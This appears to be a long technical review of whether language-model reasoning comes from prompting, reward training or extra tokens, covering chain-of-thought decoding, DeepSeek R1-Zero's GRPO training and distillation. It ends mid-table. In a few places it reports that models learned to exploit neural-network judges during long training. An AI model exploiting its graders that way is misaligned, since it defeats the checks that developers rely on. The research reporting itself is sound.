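Δ = average over the answer's tokens of (*p*₁ − *p*₂).

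Δ was 0.029 for the greedy reply and 0.994 for the reply with working. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the reply with the highest Δ contained written steps. Choosing replies by Δ, a method called chain-of-thought decoding, raised the largest PaLM 2 model's GSM8K accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples, also without a step-by-step prompt, reached only 40.6%, because nearly all the samples began with a direct answer.

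Useful steps were already among the model's likely continuations, a few places below the direct answer, so the prompt does not give the model its ability to write them. Adding "Let's think step by step" moves them to the top. With that sentence in the prompt, the same PaLM 2 model scored 75.1% from a single reply, more than chain-of-thought decoding achieved with ten. But changing how the program picks tokens can also produce the steps. The prompting view is consistent with this result if its defenders widen it from prompts to any way of getting text out of fixed weights.

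Wang and Zhou explored the limits of this result with artificial tasks. When a solution needed one or two steps, the model usually had a correct step-by-step reply somewhere among its alternatives. With three or more steps, such replies became hard to find. One task was to track whether a coin was heads or tails after several people may have flipped it. Chain-of-thought decoding raised accuracy on this task from 70% to 94% for two people, but only from 48% to 55% for four. Wang and Zhou concluded that worked examples for tasks like these do more than bring out an existing habit, because they teach the model a procedure that it then copies.

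### When models write the steps anyway

If the prompt mainly moves step-by-step text to the top, it should matter less for models that already put it there. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested this on GSM8K with three small models from 2024. Mathstral's developer had trained it specifically for mathematical reasoning, while the other two were general chat models. The last column gives the best score from any of their prompts with worked examples from the benchmark's training set:

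| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The sentence that had quadrupled GPT-3's score now added about two points to the scores of Mathstral and Qwen. Llama still gained 14 points, probably because it sometimes answered first and explained later. When asked how much water was in a mixture of drinks, it first answered 16 litres, then worked out the correct 15, and then returned to 16.

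Worked examples, the original method, now made Mathstral perform much worse. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distracted it by imposing an unfamiliar style and format. This explanation fits its score of 85.5% when the prompt contained eight of its own earlier step-by-step solutions. However, all three models are small and two years old, and the researchers used only one benchmark.

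A smaller gain from the prompt could mean that models no longer need written steps, or that they now write them even without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* by comparing step-by-step prompting with two kinds of direct answer. For the "requested" answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For the "forced" answer, they also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for working.

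Many models did not follow the request to answer directly. Across 29 open-weight models, with any built-in reasoning mode turned off, 43% of the answers on GSM8K were longer than 16 tokens. When a stricter instruction told the models not to show working under any circumstances, a third were still that long. A long answer doesn't necessarily contain working, so the researchers had a language model read a sample, and it found a real step towards the solution in 63% of the long GSM8K answers. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons the researchers examined, nothing had prevented the models from writing such steps in their supposedly direct answers.

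A little algebra explains why this shrinks the measured gain. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with written steps and *F* its accuracy without them. If a share *w* of its requested answers contain steps and score like *C*, while the rest score like *F*, then its measured direct accuracy is *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*. The apparent gain from step-by-step prompting is therefore

*C* − [*wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*] = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

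The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, it scored 16.0 points higher with step-by-step prompting than with forced answers. But 79% of its requested answers were long, so the formula predicts an apparent gain over requested answers of only 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points. The model usually wrote out steps in both of these conditions, so the small gain doesn't show that writing out steps is nearly useless to a strong model.

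The forced answers are not a perfect baseline, since starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change its behaviour in other ways. But results from rewording the request for a final answer support the same explanation. Ariel and colleagues tried several wordings on the two mathematics benchmarks. In every model whose share of long answers varied appreciably with the wording, accuracy rose with that share, while the accuracy of forced answers hardly changed.

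This evidence is mixed for the prompting view. It confirms that written steps help models whose reasoning mode is off, and that a prompt can suppress the steps as well as bring them out. When the researchers showed the models five solved questions with only the answers, the share of long answers on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. But the view's most persuasive demonstration, a model that fails until someone tells it to think, is now harder to reproduce. The 29 models gave long answers to practically every GSM8K question without any instruction about showing their working, a default that now comes from their training.

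### What must already be in the model

The main objection to the prompting view is that a prompt can only raise the probability of text the model is able to produce, and training determines what that is. Prompting for reasoning has never worked on every model. In 2022, prompting with worked examples lowered the GSM8K accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM from 4.9% to 4.1%, and smaller models generally wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helped only at around 100 billion parameters, although the 62-billion-parameter PaLM also improved, from 9.6% to 29.9%.

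Pushkin and colleagues' results show that by 2024, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters could write good solutions to the same problems. These models were no larger than the ones that had failed, so the difference came from how developers had trained them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the falling size threshold partly to fine-tuning for chain of thought. One could object that developers trained the ability into the weights and that the prompt only reveals it.

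Defenders reply that this training need not be special. Textbooks, homework forums and code comments contain a great deal of step-by-step text, and a model that learns to predict such text learns to produce it. PaLM was a base model, and so was the PaLM 2 model in which Wang and Zhou found worked solutions without asking for them. Kojima and colleagues made a similar case for GPT-3. They acknowledged that its developer had not published full details of its training data, but found no mention of special preparation for multi-step problems in the available description. They also noted that the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training, improved too.

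Wang and Zhou's comparison of two versions of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, suggests how the two positions can be reconciled. Under greedy decoding, the base version solved 9.9% of GSM8K problems and the version trained to follow instructions solved 31.2%. Chain-of-thought decoding closed most of that gap, raising the base version to 25.1% without changing any weights. So instruction training seems to have worked largely as a prompt does, by making the model more likely to start by writing out its working. Training also had a further effect, since the trained version reached 38.2% with chain-of-thought decoding.

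The reply shows that a model can produce useful working without being rewarded for correct answers, but it does not show that reasoning is open to any model. Wang and Zhou found fewer correct step-by-step responses as tasks became less like ordinary text, and nobody has shown that a prompt alone can get a solution from a model whose training contained nothing similar. A narrower, defensible version of the view is that reasoning is a way of using any model in which worked solutions are already likely enough for a prompt or a search to find. Training can also include prompting, which blurs the boundary between the two. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from a base model using a template with an instruction to write the reasoning before the answer.

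<!-- Editorial note, not part of the section: the Wharton report (Meincke and colleagues, 2025) is left out. The researcher's tool refused its arXiv version as "not to be used", and the lab's page summarises the same report. If the refusal covers only that copy, the report belongs under "When models write the steps anyway". -->

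## The view that training makes a reasoning model

People who hold the training view object that a prompt can only bring out what training has put into a model. They see long traces as an effect of training with rewards for correct answers, so they do not call a chat model a reasoning model if it writes equally long traces only because someone asked it to.

### Who holds the view

OpenAI wrote in its o1 announcement that large-scale reinforcement learning "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought". According to the company, o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails.

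Apart from o1's large lead over GPT-4o, the main evidence in the post is a pair of charts of o1's accuracy on AIME problems. One plots accuracy against train-time compute, the computation OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so steady gains require multiplying the compute repeatedly. The post gives no compute figures, so readers can't tell how much doubling the compute raises accuracy.

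The token view explains why accuracy rises with test-time compute, but not why it rises with more training. However, training may have raised accuracy partly by making the model write more, and the charts don't rule this out. OpenAI did not report whether o1's traces stayed the same length during training, and in DeepSeek's R1-Zero, accuracy and trace length rose together.

Lambert, who helped to coin the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), describes the method as a simple cycle in his post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model's weights to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats this on the same questions. If the question is the sum of all primes below 20, any response with a final answer of 77 earns a reward of 1, regardless of how the model reached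 it. Ordinary training on example replies goes through the data once or twice, whereas RLVR can go through a small set of questions hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert suggests that this makes behaviours that worked only occasionally in the base model reliable.

The International AI Safety Report combines two of the three views. Bengio and colleagues attribute recent gains to letting models process information for longer and training them to produce explicit reasoning steps. They call systems that work this way "reasoning systems", but don't say that the training must involve a reward.

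### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

OpenAI has published little about o1's training, so the standard example is R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training in detail, and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Developers usually train a base model to imitate good replies before they use reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

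Every question goes into the same template, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in which the assistant first thinks through the problem and then answers. The template also specifies one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer, but it contains no advice on how to solve the problem.

A program then scored each response in two ways:

- The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. For a maths problem, the program compares the answer with a reference and gives 1 point if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct.

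- The format reward depends on whether the response encloses its reasoning in the required tags.

The total reward is the equally weighted sum of the two. Guo and colleagues did not use another neural network as the judge because they had found that a model in long training learns to exploit such a judge's errors.

To turn rewards into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced in 2024. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, and each response receives an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group. If response *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

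*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Let *ρᵢ* be the probability of response *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(*ρᵢAᵢ*, clip(*ρᵢ*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*Aᵢ*) − β*D*.

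The clip function keeps *ρᵢ* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good response more than 1 + ε times as likely in one update doesn't increase the objective any further. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. DeepSeek set β to just 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the run.

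An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead trains a separate network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished response. This prediction is especially hard for long traces, since the model may later discard what it has written so far. Guo and colleagues add that the usual form of PPO may indirectly penalise long responses, because it applies a small penalty to every token.

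### A group of four responses

Suppose the model generates four responses to one question, covering every combination of right or wrong answer and correct or missing tags:

| Response | Accuracy reward | Format reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, no tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, with tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, no tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

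The mean reward is 1. The squared differences from it are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the variance is 2/4 = 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Dividing +1 and −1 by 0.71 gives +1.41 and −1.41. (Some programs divide by 3 instead of 4 when they compute the variance, which gives ±1.22.)

The right answer without tags and the wrong answer with them both get an advantage of 0, so at this point the tags count for as much as the solution. On a hard question they can count for more. If all four answers are wrong and two have the tags, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update teaches the model only to use the tags. A model that rarely solves problems at the start will therefore get much of its early training signal from format.

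Once every response has the tags, the format reward adds the same point to each, so only the accuracy reward can change the model. If one of four tagged responses is right, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The advantages are +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, the same as they would be without a format reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. When all responses have the tags and a share *p* of them are right, each right response has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. If only one is right, its advantage is +3.87, compared with +1 when eight are right. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on a base model that already solves some of the problems. A model that solves a problem 10% of the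 time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but at 1% the chance falls to 15%.

### Accuracy and length during training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one response per problem, and to 86.7% with a majority vote. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Accuracy on level 5 rose the most, from about 55% to 90%.

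The responses also grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation, but a change in their training settings also appears to have contributed. At step 8,200, they raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that accuracy and length both jumped as a result.

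Doubling the length limit may also have contributed to the paper's best-known observation. Partway through training, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model broke off its algebra, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again. The researchers link this to a sudden increase in the word "wait", which hardly occurred early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000, close to when they doubled the limit. They also counted ten words associated with checking and doubt, such as "verify" and "mistake", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Longer responses have room for more of these words, so the count alone doesn't show that the model checked its work at a higher rate.

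The behaviour was also present before reinforcement learning, which made it more common in R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave a range of base models 500 problems from the MATH training set and found "aha moments" in nearly all the models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages:

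1. The researchers collected R1-Zero's responses to thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote traces in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more of them in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3-Base then learned to imitate these examples, which produced a model called R1-Dev1.

2. Reinforcement learning turned R1-Dev1 into R1-Dev2. It included an extra reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language.

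3. The researchers sampled new responses from the model after this reinforcement learning and kept about 600,000 examples of reasoning with correct answers. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. They then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it to imitate all 800,000 examples, which produced R1-Dev3.

4. A second round of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps, produced R1. Its last 400 steps included rewards from neural networks that judged helpfulness and safety. The researchers kept this part short because longer training led the model to exploit the judges.

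The table compares these models with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that DeepSeek built on the same base model. Codeforces is a site for programming contests, and IF-Eval measures how often a model follows precise instructions about its output.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 59.1 | 1134 | 86.1 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 46.6 |
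| R1-Dev1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 71.7 |
| R1-Dev2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 72.0 |
| R1-Dev3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 78.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 83.3 |

The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero is probably the best single piece of evidence for the training view. Both models have the same architecture and pre-training, yet R1-Zero solves twice as many AIME problems. It is also much worse at following instructions, so the training made the model better at some things and worse at others. The advantage in mathematics also holds on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of those problems and DeepSeek-V3 solved 22%. These results don't show how much of the gap comes from longer traces, since R1-Zero and R1 also write far more than DeepSeek-V3.

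The additional training was cheap by the standards of the field. At an assumed price of $2 per graphics processor per hour, training R1-Zero cost $202,000, and the total including R1 was $294,000. These figures exclude the cost of the base model.

The training stages after R1-Zero changed R1's writing style more than its mathematical ability. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek found that users preferred traces that read like someone thinking. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that the vivid traces mainly reflect DeepSeek's design choices. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward, which was meant to make traces more readable, kept them in one language and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores.

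### What each reward contributes

The format reward can't teach a model to solve problems, because a response with a single word between the tags would receive the full reward. The tags mark where the trace begins and ends, so that a program can hide it, count its tokens or leave it out of the next turn of a conversation. This supports Raschka's description of the tags as cosmetic. The accuracy reward doesn't need the tags either, because a program can find the final answer from other markers, such as a box around it or the phrase "The answer is".

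In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K without a format reward. With a reward for the final answer alone, its accuracy was 53.75%, compared with 33.13% for the untrained model. However, the untrained model had to answer directly, so some of the gain may come from writing out steps.

Palandye and colleagues also trained a version with no separate reward for the final answer. They rewarded it for the share of its intermediate calculations that matched the reference solution, and its accuracy reached 63.73%. A definition that requires rewards for correct final answers would exclude this version, although it was more accurate than the one trained with them. However, the researchers judged only 22% of its traces logically sound on a set of 45 questions, compared with 40% for the version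 with rewards for final answers. DeepSeek had also tried to reward individual steps but gave up. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general and to tell whether one was correct, and the model could exploit a neural network that judged the steps. GSM8K avoids these problems because it supplies worked solutions with numbers to compare.

A higher score after training with an accuracy reward doesn't prove that the reward caused the improvement, because some models also improve when they are rewarded only for format or at random.

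R1 also writes traces for tasks where no accuracy reward could apply. In Lambert's comparison of responses to a request for a short poem about a goldfish, DeepSeek-V3 writes the poem immediately, while R1 first writes several paragraphs about imagery, movement and rhyme. No program can check whether a poem is correct, so R1 must have learned this in some other way. One likely source is the 200,000 examples of other tasks in its third stage of training. For some of them, DeepSeek had prompted its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to write a chain of thought before the reply. One published example is a trace for a short poem about tentacles. The examples for simple messages such as "hello" contained no trace. R1's planning of poems therefore seems to come at least partly from imitating what a chat model wrote when prompted.

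### Templates and the length bias

The template around a question can change a base model's score before any further training. Liu and colleagues found that base models generally need a template to make them answer a question instead of continuing its text. Qwen2.5 base models were an exception, and their scores improved by about 60% without the template. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba may have pre-trained these models on questions joined to their answers, which would have taught them to answer a question without a template.

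An unsuitable prompt template can make reinforcement learning seem to teach a model more than it does. Suppose a base model scores 25% with such a template and 40% with no template, and reinforcement learning with the template raises its score to 50%. Of the 25 points gained, 15 only restore what the model could already do without the template. Liu and colleagues observed this pattern, in which a mismatched template damaged the model's reasoning and reinforcement learning then rebuilt it. A fair measurement would start from the base model's best score with any template or none, a baseline that defenders of the prompting view would also want.

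Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO affects the length of responses. The standard version divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 1/500 in a response of 500 tokens, but only 1/5,000 in a response of 5,000 tokens. The training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, it favours short ones for the same reason.

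A model that often fails can thus drift towards longer responses even if the extra text doesn't improve its accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training only on right answers tends to shorten responses, while training only on wrong ones tends to lengthen them. Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which uses tokens more efficiently. The 2025 paper repeated its experiments with Dr. GRPO and found the same pattern of accuracy. The bias may therefore influence length more than ability, and growing length during training is weak evidence that a model has learned to reason better.

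### Imitation without reward

The hardest cases for the training view are models that behave like R1 although they were not trained with a reward. An early method, *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), shows how close training by imitation can be to training by reward. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with a few worked examples to write a rationale and an answer for many problems, and kept the rationales that led to correct answers. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the correct answer and prompted it to write a rationale for that answer. They then trained the model to imitate both sets of rationales and repeated the process.

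STaR uses no explicit reward. As *Generative Reward Models* (2024) sets out, the method applies the ordinary objective for imitation, which raises

log π(*r*, *y* | *x*)

for every question *x*, rationale *r* and answer *y* that passes the filter, where π is the probability the model assigns. But suppose a developer instead gave each response a reward *R* of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the weights would move in the direction of

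the average of *R* × ∇ log π(*r*, *y* | *x*),

where ∇ stands for the direction that increases the expression fastest. Wrong responses have *R* = 0 and drop out, and the correct ones contribute just as they do in imitation. As long as the responses come from the current model, keeping the correct ones for imitation is equivalent to rewarding them. Lambert likewise describes STaR as approximately a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO goes further because it also makes wrong responses less likely, whereas STaR's filter simply discards them.

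STaR also depends on the starting model. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not improve with this method even on arithmetic, because it gave too few correct answers to learn from. With yes-or-no questions, a model can often guess the right answer, so many poor rationales pass the filter.

For distillation, DeepSeek trained six smaller models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

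| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

If a reasoning model must itself have received rewards for correct answers, the weaker of these two models qualifies and the stronger one does not. The comparison doesn't show that rewards are unnecessary, because the examples contain what a much larger model discovered with their help. But they need not act on the student's own weights. (Reward can also work without a teacher. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released a month before o1, so that its training data could not have included o1's output. It solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version.)

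R1, the best-known example of a reward-trained model, is a borderline case for the same reason. In the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the base model, so R1-Dev3 had learned only by imitation. It solved 78.1% of the AIME competition mathematics problems, and the final round of reinforcement learning, the first applied to these weights, raised this to 79.8%.

### The teacher's style

Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, tested how much the choice of teacher matters. They collected traces from R1 and from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 300,000 maths problems, and kept the 242,000 problems that both solved. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and those of gpt-oss about 3,500. They then trained two 12-billion-parameter base models on each teacher's traces, by imitation alone.

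The table gives pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight responses is correct, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets:

| Base model and benchmark | Trained on gpt-oss traces | Trained on R1 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, AIME 2025 | 30.0% (12,951) | 23.3% (29,328) |
| Mistral-Nemo, MATH-500 | 88.8% (3,456) | 88.0% (14,293) |
| Nemotron-Nano, AIME 2025 | 83.3% (7,980) | 83.3% (20,179) |
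| Nemotron-Nano, MATH-500 | 98.0% (1,350) | 99.0% (5,931) |

The student models learned to write long traces from their teachers, but the extra tokens made almost no difference to accuracy. The gap between 30.0% and 23.3% is two problems. A long trace can therefore be a style that one model learns from another. Shmidman and colleagues did not report the base models' scores before training, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the students gained from imitation.

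The difference between the two base models is much larger than the difference between the teachers. Mistral-Nemo came out before the first reasoning models, so its pre-training data contained none of their traces. NVIDIA added R1 traces to the later part of Nemotron-Nano's base training. The models differ in other ways too, so the traces may not account for the whole gap. But a model called a "base model" may now have been trained on reasoning traces.

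### Whether the definition needs a reward

Lambert's definition allows for distillation, so a model can qualify without receiving reinforcement learning itself. He considers the core step in making a reasoning model to be either a large run of reinforcement learning or a large run of imitation on the outputs of a model that had received substantial RLVR. His list of notable reasoning models accordingly includes K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model whose post-training consisted only of imitation.

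This definition fits common usage better than one that strictly requires reward, but there is a good reason to keep reward in it. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it can't advance the state of the art by itself. Some model has to find the useful traces first. STaR and R1-Zero show that a model can find them by having its final answers checked, without people writing the traces.

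A definition based on training history, however, can classify identical models differently. If two models had the same weights, but one had learned from R1's traces and the other from the same text written by people, only the first would be a reasoning model. The definition also needs a threshold for "large", since s1 learned from only 1,000 traces.

DeepSeek-V3 is hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a student model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning outputs. (They also call it smaller than R1, but both have 671 billion parameters.) Yet Guo and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3 a "non-reasoning model" and compare R1 against it. If both descriptions are right, imitating a reasoning model's outputs isn't enough to make a model a reasoning model, and the amount and kind of imitation must matter too. Outsiders can seldom check the amount or the kind, because most developers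 publish little about their training data. Even developers may not know everything their models have learned from. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately use synthetic data in DeepSeek-V3-Base, but found that the web pages in the training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Under a looser version of the training view, a model is a reasoning model if training, by reward or by imitation, made it write useful intermediate steps by default. This definition includes R1, the models distilled from it and K2-V2, without having to trace which earlier models they learned from. But it also includes many ordinary chat models, at least for school mathematics, since their training already leads them to write out the steps without being asked.

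## Can a prompted model match a trained one at the same token budget?

Models such as o1 and R1 have had special training, but they also write far more tokens than ordinary chat models, so their higher scores could come from either. To separate the two, researchers can give a chat model as many tokens as the trained model uses. If the number of tokens explains the difference, the chat model should catch up. If the tokens also have to be used well, it should catch up once it has the right scaffold, meaning the prompts, votes and search programs around a model. If it still falls short, the training has probably added something that extra tokens and scaffolding can't replace.

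A chat model usually stops after a few hundred tokens, so researchers tend to spend the rest of its budget on more attempts. But separate attempts can't build on one another. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the reason why GPT-4o could not catch up with R1 by majority vote, even though GPT-4o's 16 attempts per problem used more tokens in total than R1 did. The result is consistent with the token view, which is a theory about steps in sequence.

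### What a fair test holds fixed

Ideally, the two models share a base model and differ only in the training under test. Comparisons between unrelated models can mislead. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared o1, o3 and R1 with chat models from other companies and generations, and at first concluded that reasoning training made models worse at emotional support. The paper withdrew the claim after finding no effect in 11 comparisons that switched thinking on and off within the same model. But this switch can't isolate the effect of the training, because the model has had it in both settings. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that Claude with thinking off is not the same as its base model, which outsiders can't use.

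The test should also equalise the tokens that models use, not just the tokens they are allowed. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, raising the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy by only 0.48 to 2.10 percentage points across four model families. But with the larger budget the models used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, so the result is weak evidence of how much using all 8,192 would help. A strict limit, however, can cut a model off before it answers. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), which examines such interrupted traces, one method of getting an answer from them scored 31.2 points higher than another while using only 8% more tokens.

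How a model uses its tokens matters even when the weights are the same. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests models on finding errors in the steps of mathematical proofs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scored 59.7 at low reasoning effort and 70.9 at high effort. Combining several quick judgements from the same model did not match the high-effort score. Both conditions used a trained model, so when a chat model making many short attempts loses to a reasoning model, part of the gap may come from the short attempts rather than a lack of training.

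Finally, the rule for choosing among attempts can decide the result. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's chat model Gemini 1.5 Pro attempt one AIME problem 200 times. Only one attempt gave the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the wrong answer 1, so a majority vote fails. Pass@200 counts the problem as solved because one attempt was correct, but computing it requires already knowing the answer.

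### GPT-4o and o1 on AIME

OpenAI published a small comparison of this kind in the appendix to its o1 announcement. The table gives accuracy in percent for one attempt and for a majority vote over 64:

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote | GPQA Diamond, one attempt | GPQA Diamond, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
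| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |

(The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME instead of 9.3%, without explaining the difference.) Voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score by about four points, but o1 still scored 61 points higher with a single attempt. It therefore seems unlikely that o1 is just GPT-4o with more samples.

The comparison is not decisive, however, because OpenAI has not said whether the two models share a base model, and they may differ in training data and other post-training. The table also leaves out token counts. If GPT-4o wrote 500 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts would total 32,000 tokens, which might be more or less than o1 used at the maximum setting OpenAI chose for the test. The vote also doesn't show how often GPT-4o found the right answer in a minority of its attempts. A better way of choosing among attempts can matter a great deal, since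 o1 went from 83% with a vote over 64 attempts to 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000.

### Chat models with 256 attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave chat models much larger budgets in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, first titled *Think Deep, Think Fast*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models 256 attempts per question for majority voting. The reasoning models, including five distilled from R1, had 100 attempts each. The voting benchmarks were MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond.

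Wang and colleagues' most useful comparison is between Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, because DeepSeek made the second by training the first on examples from its R1 model. Even with 256 attempts, the original Llama did not reach the accuracy of the distilled version, which needed far less computation to reach its peak. The researchers plot these results as curves but do not list the scores. They report that even with ten times the computation, the chat models they tested could not match the reasoning models, and they call the level where the chat models stopped improving the "reasoning floor". A chat model was sometimes the better choice, but only at very small budgets.

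Wang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the difference, but their main pair of models can't show that because the distilled Llama learned only by imitation. The comparison does show that some kind of training gave the model an advantage that repeated sampling did not.

The plateau also arises partly because voting soon settles on the model's most common answer. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro was no more accurate on AIME when voting over 10,000 attempts than over 50. Wang and colleagues tried other methods, such as having the model grade its attempts or revise them one after another. For chat models, these sometimes did better than voting but did not close the gap. They did not try a separately trained checker, which they acknowledge might help chat models more.

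The reasoning models needed their tokens too. When Wang and colleagues cut the traces short and forced an answer, accuracy eventually fell to the level of the chat models. (With many parallel attempts, a trained model can do without its trace more easily, as *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports for low token budgets.)

### A chat model that checks its own work

The best counterexample comes from Zhao and colleagues, who replaced the vote with a search. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 200 solutions to each problem, and then judged each solution repeatedly. If several had nearly the same score, it compared them in pairs. Nothing in the process used the correct answers or changed the model's weights. The table gives the number of problems solved:

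| Method | AIME 2024 (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
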